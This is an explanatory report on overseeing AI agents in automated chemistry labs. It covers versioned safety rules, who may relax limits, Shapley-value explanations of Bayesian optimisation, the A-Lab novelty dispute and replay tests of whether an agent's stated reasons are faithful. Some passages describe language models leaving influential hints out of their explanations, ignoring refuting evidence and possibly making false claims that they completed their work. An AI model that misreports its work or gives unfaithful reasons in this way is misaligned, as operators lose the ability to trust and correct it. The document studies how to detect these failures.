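Disagreement between experts about a hazard would make the agent more likely to try it. Suppose the chemist considers very dilute acid harmless with a trace of bleach and the safety officer doesn't. In a preference model, their conflicting answers make the prediction less certain, and the formula gives uncertain preferences less weight. If the uncertainty $\sigma_\pi^2$ for the refused mixture rises from 1 to 4 in the example above, the preference's weight at the first experiment drops from 0.48 to 0.20. The combined prediction rises to 68%, and the agent chooses the refused mixture immediately.

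*Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) mentions systems that estimate how reliable an expert is. Such estimates make sense for predictions of yield, because the results soon show who was right, but they can't settle a dispute about a mixture nobody is going to make. A simpler rule is to apply the stricter limit until a named person decides. That person should be whoever is responsible for the hazard, which here is the safety officer.

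But if the stricter limit always applies, prohibitions accumulate. Banning bleach would be the quickest response to the chemist's warning, but on the Toronto plate it would have removed two of the six oxidant systems before anyone had measured them. The agent also collects no data in a forbidden region, so its own experiments can never show that a ban was excessive. Each rule should therefore have a review date, but it should stay in force until somebody has reviewed it.

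The reviewer needs to know why the rule exists. An invented record for the bleach rule might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Never combine any acid with any hypochlorite solution, in any container, including waste |
| Reason | Releases chlorine gas |
| Origin | Chemist refused a proposed addition to well C4 on 12 March |
| Version | 2; version 1 named only acetic acid |
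| Must refuse | Citric acid into sodium hypochlorite |
| Must allow | Bleach into water; acetic acid into a well with no bleach |
| Next review | 12 September, by the safety officer |

The two rows of test cases let anyone check a rule's new wording in a simulation before it takes effect. The system should save the rule's version number with each experiment, so that later readers can tell whether the agent avoided a region because the results were poor or because a rule forbade it. When a rule changes, the software should recheck waiting experiments, since they passed under the old version.

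Relaxing a limit should require more authority than tightening it, because an unwise relaxation can injure someone, while an unnecessary restriction delays some experiments until somebody lifts it. An agent that uses Bayesian optimisation may also explore a newly opened region with no data first, because the method tends to favour uncertain regions.

It makes sense to let anyone who sees a hazard, including the night operator, tighten a limit at once, and the agent could be allowed to do so too. Relaxing a limit should require the safety officer's agreement and a written reason, and the agent should not have permission to do it. These arrangements are a judgement based on how the methods work and still need testing in a working laboratory.

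The software also needs a way to tell the two kinds of change apart. If $C$ is the set of experiments that the rules permit, a change only tightens the rules when every experiment in the new set was also in the old one:

$$C_{\text{new}} \subseteq C_{\text{old}}$$

Everything else counts as a relaxation, even if it looks like a clarification. Changing "any acid" to "any strong acid" makes the rule more precise and also permits acetic acid again. Lowering the classifier's threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 is a relaxation, and so is retraining the classifier if that lets new experiments through. One way to prevent the classifier from loosening the rules by itself is to let it choose only within the written ones:

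$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{x \in C,\ p(x)\,\ge\,0.95} \mathrm{EI}(x)$$

The classifier can then add prohibitions to the written rules but cannot remove any. Preferences can still influence the ranking of the remaining experiments, and it does no harm if their influence weakens over time.

Anyone may tighten a limit at once, except for a run already in progress. In the ethanol example, lowering the maximum temperature during the reaction could let unreacted reagent build up to a dangerous level. A tighter limit should therefore apply immediately to experiments that have not started, while a reaction already under way should follow its own procedure for reaching a safe state.

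## Asking the agent for its reasons

An operator who types "why?" into a chat window gets an answer from the language model, whichever part of the system made the decision. If a Bayesian optimiser chose the temperature and a validator confirmed that it was within limits, the language model is describing calculations it didn't carry out. The operator can often get a better answer from the optimiser's surrogate model, the validator, a document the agent cited, or the trace, which is the ordered record of the agent's requests, tool calls, results and refusals.

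| Operator's question | Where to look | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Why this experiment? | The optimiser's score, or a language model's own account and the documents it cites | Whether the account describes what determined the choice |
| Why not that one? | The scores of both, and the list of permitted options | Why an option was never on the list |
| How sure are you? | The surrogate model's uncertainty | Errors in the model itself |
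| Which safety limit applied? | The constraint checker | Hazards that nobody wrote a limit for |
| What evidence would change the choice? | A recalculated score, or a recorded hypothesis and the result it predicts | Whether the agent will act on that evidence |
| What happened when it failed? | The trace and the raw data | The cause |

These pairings follow from how the parts work, but hardly anyone has tested them with operators. Most of the evidence below comes from simulations, stored data or research done entirely on computers.

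### Why this experiment?

Suppose an optimiser is comparing two versions of the ethanol reaction from the earlier sections, in which a pump feeds in one reagent. The numbers are invented.

| Experiment | Temperature | Feed time | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Score, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 °C | 60 minutes | 62% | 4 | 66 |
| B | 68 °C | 15 minutes | 55% | 12 | **67** |

The optimiser picks B over A, although it predicts a lower yield for B. If an operator asks why, the accurate answer is that the model has little data near B, so running B would provide more information than running A.

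That answer should make the operator ask why there are so few data. Perhaps nobody has collected them yet, or perhaps chemists have avoided such a fast feed because unreacted reagent can build up and then react all at once. The uncertainty of 12 doesn't show which explanation is right, because it refers only to the yield. The plan validator would pass both experiments, since both target temperatures are below its maximum of 69 °C, unless somebody has also set a limit on the feed rate. So before approving B, the operator needs to find out whether anyone has fed the reagent this fast and, if so, how much heat it released.

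A language model has no such score to break down. It can explain a choice, but only a separate test can show whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it states what actually determined the choice. Its citations are easier to check. The Toronto agent can search the web and OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly papers. If it says that a paper reports good yields with permanganate, the chemist can check the paper. That can confirm the claim, but the agent may still have chosen permanganate for another reason.

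### Dividing the score among the settings

B differs from an ordinary experiment in both temperature and feed time, and the operator may want to know how much each contributed to its high score. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here they divide B's score among its settings.

The calculation starts from the average experiment and changes one setting at a time to its value in B. In this invented example, the settings not yet fixed are averaged over the whole search space:

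| Settings fixed at B's values | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 6 | 56 |
| Temperature | 56 | 7 | 63 |
| Feed time | 48 | 10 | 58 |
| Both | 55 | 12 | 67 |

Fixing the temperature first raises the predicted yield by 6, from 50 to 56. Fixing it after the feed time raises the predicted yield by 7, from 48 to 55. Neither order is more correct than the other, so the Shapley value is the average, 6.5. For $p$ settings, the general formula is

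$$\phi_j(v) = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(p-1-|S|)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over every group of settings that leaves out setting $j$, and $v(S)$ is the average value when only the settings in $S$ are fixed. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the settings in $S$ come before $j$. The contributions always add up to the difference between the chosen experiment and the average one, and a setting that never changes the value gets zero.

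Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration*, apply this to the acquisition function. Their method, ShapleyBO, uses the fact that the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values:

$$\phi_j(\mu + \kappa\sigma) = \phi_j(\mu) + \kappa\,\phi_j(\sigma)$$

The first term on the right is the setting's contribution to the predicted benefit, and the second is its contribution to exploration. For experiment B, they come out as follows:

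| Setting | Predicted benefit | Exploration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | +6.5 | +1.5 | +8 |
| Feed time | −1.5 | +4.5 | +3 |

The model predicts that the short feed lowers the yield. The short feed raises the score only because few experiments have tried it, so an operator who saw only the totals would think it was a small advantage. The setting that could cause an accident accounts for three quarters of the exploration.

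Rodemann and colleagues tested whether such information helps a person decide when to overrule the optimiser. They used data from 15 people who had lifted a light load while wearing a soft robotic suit that supports the back. The suit has one setting for help with lifting and another for lowering. The wearers had compared pairs of settings and said which they preferred. The team used these answers to estimate how much each wearer would like any combination.

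A second Bayesian optimiser simulated the human decisions in the experiment. It started with 90 data points, compared with the main optimiser's three. It replaced the main optimiser's proposal when the balance between the two settings' predicted benefits differed too much from the balance in its own choices. For all 15 wearers, this team did better than the main optimiser alone, the simulated person alone and two teams with other rules for intervening. The advantage was statistically significant for 10 wearers.

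The result shows that Shapley values contain information that a well-informed partner could use. Because the person in the study was simulated, it didn't test whether a real chemist would read the values correctly. When Rodemann and colleagues drastically cut the simulated person's prior knowledge, all the teams did worse than the optimiser alone. An explanation may therefore be little help to an operator who doesn't know enough to disagree with it.

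### What the operator sees

Designers of explanation displays mostly put several of these numbers on one screen. For the simulated fusion experiments, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues show each candidate's predicted output, uncertainty and acquisition value. They add Shapley values and LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction. They hope that experts will discard a candidate if the settings identified as important make no physical sense. Shapley values and LIME can disagree. The team presents this as a source of complementary views, but an operator with ten shots a day may want to know which one to believe.

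The software from Adachi and colleagues calculates each setting's importance separately for the surrogate model and for the acquisition function. The distinction is useful because a setting can matter a lot to the yield but hardly at all to the choice of the next experiment. After each result, the software also estimates the probability that the expert picked the right candidate.

*Explainable Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes another approach, TNTRules, which turns the model into a ranked list of "if–then" rules about which settings to adjust and within what ranges. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) tested its output on 213 people recruited online. Participants adjusted a simulated machine to produce a soft-boiled egg, with five attempts per egg. They cooked three eggs with only the optimiser's recommended settings,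 then three more with an explanation as well. The explanation was a bar chart for one group, rules for another and a short text for the third.

Participants succeeded with 29% of the eggs without an explanation and 54% with one, and the study found no significant difference between the three formats. But the eggs without explanations always came first, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. The explanations also included which settings to change and, in the rules and the text, the range of values to use, so they worked partly as hints. This is a good reason for a laboratory to show the operator where the model predicts improvement. The egg tasks did not test whether people would notice a dangerous proposal.

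### Why not that one?

Operators often have a particular alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers "why B rather than A?" by giving only the differences that led the agent to choose B. Here, B's predicted yield is 7 points lower and its uncertainty is 8 points higher, so with κ = 1, B scores 1 point higher than A.

This is more useful than a general account of why B is good, because it shows how close the decision was. The Shapley values above compare B with the average experiment, so they don't directly answer a question about A. For that, they would have to be calculated with A's settings as the baseline.

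The agent can also leave out an experiment for reasons other than its score. A run at 75 °C is missing because the validator rejects it, and a run in methanol is missing because nobody included methanol in the search space. The operator's response depends on the reason, because overruling a low score is a scientific choice, while adding methanol requires a new hazard assessment.

Language-model agents often pass over an alternative because they never considered it. In the crystallisation campaign described earlier, the agent optimised yield and left out purity. If a chemist had asked why, the model could easily have given a sensible argument for ignoring purity, even if it had never weighed purity against yield.

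One remedy is to make the software list the options before the model chooses. *El Agente Gráfico* (Bai, Aldossary and colleagues, 2026) does this for computational chemistry. It lays out each workflow as a graph, with operations as nodes and permitted next steps as arrows. At a decision point, the model receives only the permitted steps and the inputs each one needs. The model picks a step, and the software validates the inputs before running it. In one task, after optimising a molecule's shape, the model chose to calculate its vibrations because the user wanted free energies, which require a check that the shape is stable.

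The operator can then see whether the alternative was on the list. The software also records failures and the origin of each result, separately from the conversation containing the model's explanations. This structure doesn't necessarily make an agent slower. With the same language model, Bai and colleagues' system took an average of 404 seconds per exercise, compared with 1,827 for the team's earlier system. But the earlier system divided the work among many agents, so the graphs may not account for all of the difference.

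### How sure are you?

A surrogate model's uncertainty can have two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as having no runs with a fast feed, and more data will reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the process itself, such as a pump that delivers a slightly different amount each time. An operator who sees a 12 on the screen might run a cautious small-scale trial if the uncertainty is epistemic, or get a better pump if it is aleatoric.

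Rodemann and colleagues extended ShapleyBO to separate them. They tested it on a mathematical function in which one setting caused nearly all the noise and the other had more effect on the result. Over 30 runs, the method attributed almost all the noise avoidance to the noisy setting, and about three times as much predicted benefit to the other setting as to the noisy one. Both attributions matched the function's design, although a real laboratory has to estimate its noise from a few repeats.

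A low uncertainty can also be misleading. In *Explainability and human intervention in autonomous scanning probe microscopy*, Liu, Ziatdinov and colleagues (2023) developed displays for a microscope that chooses where to measure next. The microscope starts with an image of the whole sample, here a film of lead titanate. At each chosen point, it measures how the material's electrical polarisation responds to a changing voltage, which gives a loop-shaped curve. A surrogate model learns to predict one property of the loop, such as its area, from the patch of the image around that point.

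During the run, the operator can follow the average uncertainty, the predicted value and uncertainty of the next point, and a map of the points measured so far. In this study, many of the points lay along the boundaries between large regions of different polarisation, and few lay in the fine stripes that covered most of the surface. That may mean the loops are largest at the boundaries, which would be a discovery. But the team warns that when points crowd into one part of an image, the cause is often an instrument effect such as tilt, so somebody who knows the microscope has to decide which explanation is right.

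The map matters because an operator watching only the uncertainty curve can miss a search that has gone wrong. *Unraveling the Impact of Initial Choices and In-Loop Interventions on Learning Dynamics* (2024) describes "exploratory stagnation", in which the uncertainty fell smoothly while real measurements clustered around a few points and neglected the rest of the sample. Possible remedies include changing the target property, giving more weight to exploration, and interrupting the run to choose new starting points.

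When an agent is unsure of a measurement, a chemist can sometimes do more with a limit and the reason for it than with a single number such as "70% confident". In the weakest wells of the Toronto campaign, the ratio of carbon isotopes didn't fit a molecule with 14 carbon atoms, which revealed an impurity hidden under the dye's signal. The agent therefore reported the amounts of dye in those wells as upper bounds.

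### Which safety limit applied?

The program that enforced a limit is the right place to find out why it refused a request. Liu and colleagues designed the Toronto checks to return structured error messages, so the operator can see which check refused the request without relying on the language model's explanation.

A step that passed needs the same kind of record. Otherwise, the agent can only tell the operator that it passed. The record should include the value the software checked, the limit it compared the value with, and the version of that limit. The version matters because people change limits during a campaign, as the Toronto researcher did.

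Suppose the safety officer asks why experiment B is safe. A useless answer would be that the temperature is within the approved range and the procedure follows standard practice for reactions that release heat. Both statements could be true. But the officer can't check "standard practice", and the answer leaves out the fast feed altogether. An invented useful answer might look like this:

| Part of the answer | Entry for experiment B | Source |
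|---|---|---|
| Limit checked | Target of 68 °C; maximum 69 °C, version 3 of the rule | Plan validator |
| Backup | Heater and feed pump stop when the liquid reaches 72 °C; last tested on 4 March | Interlock settings and test log |
| Not checked | Feed time of 15 minutes; no rule covers it | Comparison of the plan with the list of rules |
| Nearest earlier run | 65 °C with a 45-minute feed; the liquid peaked at 67 °C | Trace and sensor data |
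| Missing evidence | Heat released during a 15-minute feed | No measurement on file |
| Conclusion | Nobody has shown that this step is safe | Safety officer to decide |

Asking an agent why a step is safe assumes that the step is safe, and a useful answer does not accept that assumption. The agent will tend to look for supporting reasons, so the form it fills in needs compulsory rows for what nobody has checked. Ordinary software can complete most of the form by copying values from the validator and the log. A language model could help find the nearest earlier run, but it shouldn't be able to edit the limits or the test date.

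### What evidence would change the choice?

With an optimiser, the operator can calculate the answer. A and B have equal scores when

$$62 + 4\kappa = 55 + 12\kappa$$

which gives κ = 0.875. Below that value, the optimiser picks A. It would also pick A if new data raised A's predicted yield by more than 1 point or cut B's uncertainty to below 11. A choice that depends on such small changes is a poor reason to accept an unfamiliar hazard, and the operator could simply run A.

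The microscopy study also examines what would have happened with a different target. The software had searched for points with a large loop area but stored every complete loop, so Liu, Ziatdinov and colleagues could use the same points to train models of two other properties. The model for the loop's height improved in much the same way as the original, while the model for the voltage needed to reverse the polarisation followed a slightly different course. An earlier version of the study, *Post-Experiment Forensics and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions in Explainable Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy* (2023), notes that this comparison works only one step at a time. With another target, the microscope would have moved to a different point next, and there are no data from that route. The team used a complete set of stored measurements, so no operator changed a live experiment.

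Language-model agents need a different kind of record, because their choices often depend on a hypothesis about why something happens. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, cite an analysis of agents' traces in which the agents ignored evidence in about two thirds of cases. After a result had refuted a belief, they revised it only about a quarter of the time. The paper proposes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a set of tools that makes an agent record its hypotheses and what happens to them:

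1. The agent registers a hypothesis with a result that it predicts, a probability that it is true, and a written reason for that probability.
2. After a test, the agent attaches the result as evidence and marks it as supporting, refuting or inconclusive.
3. The agent states a new probability. For computed and analytical results, the software accepts a change only if the agent has certified that the test was sound.
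4. The agent can mark the hypothesis as supported at a probability of 0.8 or more, or as refuted at 0.2 or less. It shelves a hypothesis that it can't test further, with a reason.

The agent can also refine a hypothesis or merge several into a new one, but only after testing them. The software adds each event to a permanent log and never overwrites an entry, so an operator can see which result changed the agent's stated belief and by how much.

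Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on three problems about crystal structures, using a fixed computer model of the forces between atoms. In one of them, the agent proposed an explanation based on the electronic structure of the metal atoms, and its score fell from 0.50 to 0.14 in light of the evidence. A refined version fell from 0.58 to 0.18. Another idea rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests and became part of the final rule. The agent reached a conclusion on every hypothesis in all three problems.

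The team also ran the protocol three times and compared it with three runs of an agent that only made and revised plans. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, 78% of the steps that recorded evidence led directly to an update. Part of this difference comes from the tools, because the protocol's tool for attaching evidence also prompts the agent for a new probability, and the planning agent had no such tool. The comparison shows that the protocol produces a record, but not that it makes the conclusions more accurate.

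The record is also only as reliable as the agent, which chooses its own probabilities and certifies its own tests. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 was overturned, and Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested the hypotheses it rated most likely hard enough. Weaker models used the protocol less fully. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved on average, and in one run GPT-4.1 registered three hypotheses, ran calculations and never attached the results to any of them. All the work was computational and done without human input. A laboratory could have a person or a separate program certify the evidence rather than the agent.

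### What happened when it failed?

The trace should let the operator reconstruct a failure in order: what the agent requested, with which values, what each check returned, what the instrument did and what the agent did next. The timing of each record also matters. The Toronto server creates an entry for each measurement before the request joins the instrument's queue, so a run that never starts still leaves a record. The software then checks the run's status immediately to catch a failed launch. If the system created entries only for finished files, a failed run would look the same as one nobody had requested.

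The Toronto system also stores raw files, analyses and successive versions of the plan, so someone can repeat the agent's interpretation later. It attributes each action to the owner of the project's shared room. When several people work on a project, the owner may not be the person supervising at the time, so a laboratory with night shifts would need to log the supervisor separately.

Even a complete trace gives only the sequence of events. When the diluted dyes in the VERID experiment came out wrong, the agent blamed poor mixing, and only a video revealed that the pipette tips were too low. An agent's diagnosis is better recorded as a hypothesis, along with the result that would count against it. For a well with no dye signal, the agent might list a failed injection and a failed reaction as possible causes, and name the internal standard as the way to tell them apart. The operator can then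 check the internal standard's peak in the raw data before deciding whether to repeat the injection or abandon the recipe.

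## Checking whether an explanation is true

Suppose an agent is screening oxidants on a plate and writes, "Well 12 made the most dye. I measured it twice. I tried it because the signal had been rising with the amount of oxidant." Each of these sentences can be false while the other two are true. Another well may have made more dye. The agent may have measured well 12 only once. Or the agent may have picked well 12 because that well came last in the list, and cited the trend only afterwards.

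An operator who wants to know whether such an explanation is true therefore has three separate things to check:

| | Question | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the scientific claim right? | Measure independently, with a method that could give a different answer |
| Accuracy of the report | Did the agent do what it reported? | Compare the report with the trace |
| Faithfulness | Did the stated reason determine the choice? | Replay the decision with the alleged reason changed |

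Working laboratories have published good evidence on correctness and a little on the accuracy of reports. The evidence on faithfulness comes mostly from language models answering questions, not operating laboratory instruments.

### How the Toronto team checked the chemistry

In the Toronto campaign, the agent concluded that the signal it was comparing across wells came from the azo dye, and that permanganate had produced the most of this dye. Liu and colleagues checked these conclusions in several ways, which could expose different mistakes.

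| Check | What it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review by three organic chemists | A misread spectrum | A different compound that looks much the same |
| A synthesised sample of the dye | A different compound with the same mass | A mistake in preparing the plate |
| Separate integration of the peaks | Wrong peak sizes | A bad injection, or a mistake in preparing the plate |

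The agent had identified the dye partly from an ion with a mass-to-charge ratio of 211, which the dye should produce when it gains a proton. The three chemists independently reviewed the evidence and judged it consistent with the dye, but other molecules can produce an ion with the same ratio, so the compound could still have been something else. The team then made the dye using a known reaction with manganese dioxide and ran it through the instrument. The sample matched the signal from the wells in both the separation and the mass spectrum. A wrong compound would be much less likely to pass that test than to look plausible to a chemist.

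To check the ranking, the team measured the areas under the peaks again in the instrument manufacturer's software. The area under a peak shows how much of the compound was present. The same permanganate well ranked first in both analyses, and the best wells of the next three oxidant systems reached only about 7–8% of its signal.

The two analyses gave different results for small amounts of dye. In nine wells where the agent had reported some dye, the manufacturer's software listed none. The software's peak table left out peaks below about 8% of the best well's peak area, so the missing entries don't show that the agent invented its results. Before treating a disagreement as the agent's mistake, the operator needs to know what the other method can detect.

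These checks only establish whether the agent interpreted the data correctly. The chemists could agree with it about every peak and still not know whether it had described its actions accurately or why it had measured the wells in that order.

The checks also support some scientific claims better than others. These are the signals from the four permanganate wells, as percentages of the strongest:

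| Permanganate added (equivalents) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's analysis | 30 | 78 | 27 | 100 |
| Manufacturer's software | 34 | 85 | 27 | 100 |

Even the weakest permanganate well gave more than three times the signal of the best well with any other oxidant, so the choice of oxidant looks fairly well supported. The claim that four equivalents is the best amount is weaker. The signal falls by about two thirds between one and two equivalents and then rises almost fourfold. There may be a chemical reason, or somebody may have made a pipetting mistake in one well. The two integrations can't show which, because they used the same data files. Repeating the reactions would help to tell, but the team ran each condition in only one well.

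Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, points out that a successful validation doesn't determine how strong a claim it supports. The paper is theoretical and has no new experimental data, but it usefully proposes pairing each claim with a stronger one that the evidence does not yet support. For the Toronto plate, the claim might be "permanganate made more dye than the other oxidants on this plate", and the stronger, unsupported claim might be "four equivalents is the best amount".

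### When the agent misjudges the cause

When bubbles formed in Genentech's protein samples, as described earlier, a wrong explanation led to the wrong remedy. Retrying a command is a sensible response to a temporary software error, but here it made the foam worse. According to Anthropic, the researchers had to guide Claude to recognise that the errors from foaming were physical failures rather than software bugs, and that only physical corrections would help.

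An explanation like this could pass the other two checks and still be wrong about the cause of the error. The trace would correctly show that the agent sent a command and received an error, and the agent's stated reason would be faithful if it did retry because it blamed the software.

The trace may not be enough to find the cause, because a bug and a foaming sample can produce the same error message. An operator could look at the well, or run the same commands on a well of plain water. The software or the instrument would be the more likely cause if the error recurred with water, and the sample would be if it didn't.

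A person who has pipetted protein solutions by hand would probably think of bubbles quickly. In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) worry that young scientists who train in self-driving laboratories may never acquire this kind of knowledge. Their article is an opinion piece, not a study of such scientists, but the concern is reasonable because a laboratory that relies on people to correct the agent's physical diagnoses has to keep people who can do it.

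### The A-Lab dispute

The argument over A-Lab in Berkeley was about what its robots had made. The lab mixes powders, heats them in a furnace and measures the product by X-ray diffraction, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Machine-learning models predict which compounds are present. Automated Rietveld refinement then adjusts a pattern calculated from the crystal structures of those compounds to match the measured one as closely as possible.

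In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy, Fei and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Two more followed after people reground and reheated some of the samples.

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon raised objections on X, then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton on a full analysis. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, the resulting paper, concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Of the 36 samples that the original paper had classed as full successes, 35 had at least one of these problems:

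| Problem | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different crystal structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted order, and a known disordered version existed | 24 |
| Other researchers had already reported the compound | 3 |

The most common problem concerns how metal atoms are arranged in a crystal. In a crystal with two metals, each metal can have its own set of positions, which makes the crystal ordered, or the two can share the same positions at random, which makes it disordered. The database A-Lab took its targets from contains only ordered structures, because disorder is hard to compute. The software could therefore classify a target as new when it was an ordered version of a disordered compound that chemists already knew.

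A diffraction pattern can sometimes distinguish the ordered form of a compound from the disordered form. The ordered form of one target, a magnesium nickel oxide, should give an additional peak near 21 degrees. A-Lab's pattern lacked this peak and fitted a well-known disordered mixture of the two metals' oxides. For another target, which contained tin, antimony and lead, the two forms give almost identical patterns, partly because tin and antimony scatter X-rays so similarly. Even an excellent fit to the ordered structure could not show that A-Lab had made it rather than the disordered compound, which chemists described in the 1980s.

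Leeman and colleagues conclude that automated refinement is not yet reliable and that predictions of new materials often neglect disorder. They also warn anyone claiming a new material against looking only for evidence that the target is present. The alternative is to ask whether known compounds, including leftover starting materials, would explain the pattern just as well. An operator can test any agent's conclusion the same way, by asking what else would have produced the result and whether anyone ruled it out.

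Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he provided additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That argument defends the demonstration of the robots and software but not the claim that the materials were new, because whether a material is new doesn't depend on who analysed it.

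In the formal correction that followed in 2026, *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They had also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and they confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They removed one further compound because the training data had included it by mistake. Reviewers assessed the new analysis. The 36 confirmed compounds are not the same set as the 36 samples the critics examined.

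The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) no longer has "novel" in its title and reports 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63% instead of 71%. The one-sentence summary in the PubMed Central copy still gives the old figure of 41 novel compounds.

The critics were largely right about novelty, which the corrected paper no longer claims. The two sides disagreed about identification partly because they applied different tests. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produced either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. Leeman and colleagues asked whether A-Lab had made the ordered structure that the database predicted, so a partly disordered sample could pass the team's test but fail theirs. The two sides also disagreed about how well the patterns fitted.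 The team had the original data, while the critics reconstructed the patterns from published graphs and acknowledged that their fits were not definitive.

How much checking a conclusion needs depends on what people will do with it. According to the corrected paper, A-Lab's software is generally reliable about the main compound in a sample but may not settle what else is in a mixture. That may be good enough for choosing the next recipe, where a mistake means another run, but not for announcing a discovery. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that a knowledgeable person still had to determine what the laboratory had made, at least until software could handle atoms sharing positions.

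### Did the agent do what it reported?

A program can do much of the comparison between a report and the trace, as long as the agent can't edit the trace. In Toronto, the software records every tool call, and the agent can't alter that history or delete records.

A program can check a report in a fixed format far more easily than a paragraph. In the simulated campaigns, the agent had to end with a structured summary that listed the highest valid measurement for each oxidant system and the column it came from. A program can look up each of these entries in the campaign's records. The instructions also told the agent not to turn missing or invalid values into results. In all 23 campaigns, the agent named a condition as the best only if it had measured it. This is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of false report, from one model working on one plate.

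False claims of completeness are easy to miss. Suppose the Toronto agent had written, "I repeated all the failed wells." The physical campaign had two wells without usable data, B2 and C4, and the agent repeated only B2. The sentence would look fine in a summary, but a list of injections would show that C4 was not repeated.

The comparison also needs a clear scope, because a report and a trace that cover different periods can disagree even when both are right. "I used 20 injections" would be true of the approved campaign but false of the whole project, which used 32. Liu and colleagues exported the trace before the agent's last attempt to measure B2 again, so their count of 12 refusals doesn't include the refusal of that attempt.

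A trace contains commands and responses, and neither shows for certain what happened in the vessel. Where possible, the program should also compare the report with instrument readings, such as the signal from the internal standard.

Records of an agent's reasoning need the same protection as records of its actions. In the Toronto interface, clearing the chat resets the log of the agent's reasoning but leaves the campaign records intact. Someone checking later could still see which wells the agent measured, but might not have the explanations it gave at the time.

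### Why a good choice still needs a faithful reason

An operator might not care why the agent made a good choice, but the reason matters when the operator uses it to predict what the agent will do next. In an invented example, an agent sets a reaction in ethanol to 65 °C and explains that this is safely below ethanol's boiling point of 78 °C. The statement is correct, and the trace confirms the temperature. A month later, a chemist switches the solvent to diethyl ether, which boils at about 35 °C. An operator who believed the explanation would expect the agent to lower the temperature, but it may not do so if it chose 65 °C for some other reason.

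If the boiling point really determined the temperature, the agent should now choose a lower temperature. If it had copied 65 °C from an old protocol and added the explanation afterwards, it may well copy 65 °C again. A plan validator with the right limit would block that plan, but an operator who believed the explanation might not have thought to update the limit.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives operators little reason to trust such explanations without checking them. In one common experiment, researchers ask a language model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint. In experiments from 2025, even models trained to reason step by step often left the hint out of their explanations.

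Other work from 2025 was more reassuring about problems too difficult for a model to solve without writing out intermediate steps. Those steps tended to reveal much more about what the model had relied on. Choosing the next well is probably closer to the experiments with hints, because an agent can favour the last well in a list without writing out any steps.

The 2026 paper by Takahara and Mizoguchi, discussed in the previous section, raises a related concern, that scientific agents often ignore evidence. An operator therefore can't assume a result influenced the agent just because it appears in the record, even if the agent isn't hiding its reasons. Asking the agent whether it gave its real reason doesn't solve the problem, because its answer comes from the same model and needs the same check.

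### A replay test

A replay test gives the agent the same decision again with the alleged reason removed. If the reason mattered, the choice should change.

The numbers in this example are invented. The agent from the beginning of this section has measured wells 9, 10 and 11, which contain increasing amounts of oxidant and gave signals of 20, 35 and 50. It chooses well 12 next and gives the rising trend as its reason. The operator restores the records to their state just before the choice and runs the decision 20 times, because a language model doesn't always give the same answer. The agent picks well 12 in 18 of the 20 runs.

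The operator then changes all three signals to 35. This keeps their average the same but removes the trend. Everything else stays as it was, and the agent makes the decision another 20 times.

| Signals in wells 9, 10 and 11 | Runs that choose well 12 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 35, 50 (original) | 18 of 20 | Starting point for comparison |
| 35, 35, 35 (trend removed) | 17 of 20 | Counts against the stated reason |
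| 35, 35, 35 (a different possible outcome) | 4 of 20 | Supports the stated reason |

The effect of the trend is the difference between the two rates:

$$\Delta = P(\text{well 12} \mid \text{original data}) - P(\text{well 12} \mid \text{trend removed})$$

If the agent still chooses well 12 in 17 of 20 runs without the trend, the effect is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the trend probably had little to do with the choice. If it chooses well 12 in only 4 of the 20 runs, the effect is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. If the trend made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance in only about one test in 60,000.

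A small difference is harder to interpret. With 20 runs of each version, a result of 17 is still compatible with the trend having changed the choice in up to about a quarter of runs. Three runs of each would be nearly useless, because even a change from 3 out of 3 to 0 out of 3 could occur by chance about one time in ten.

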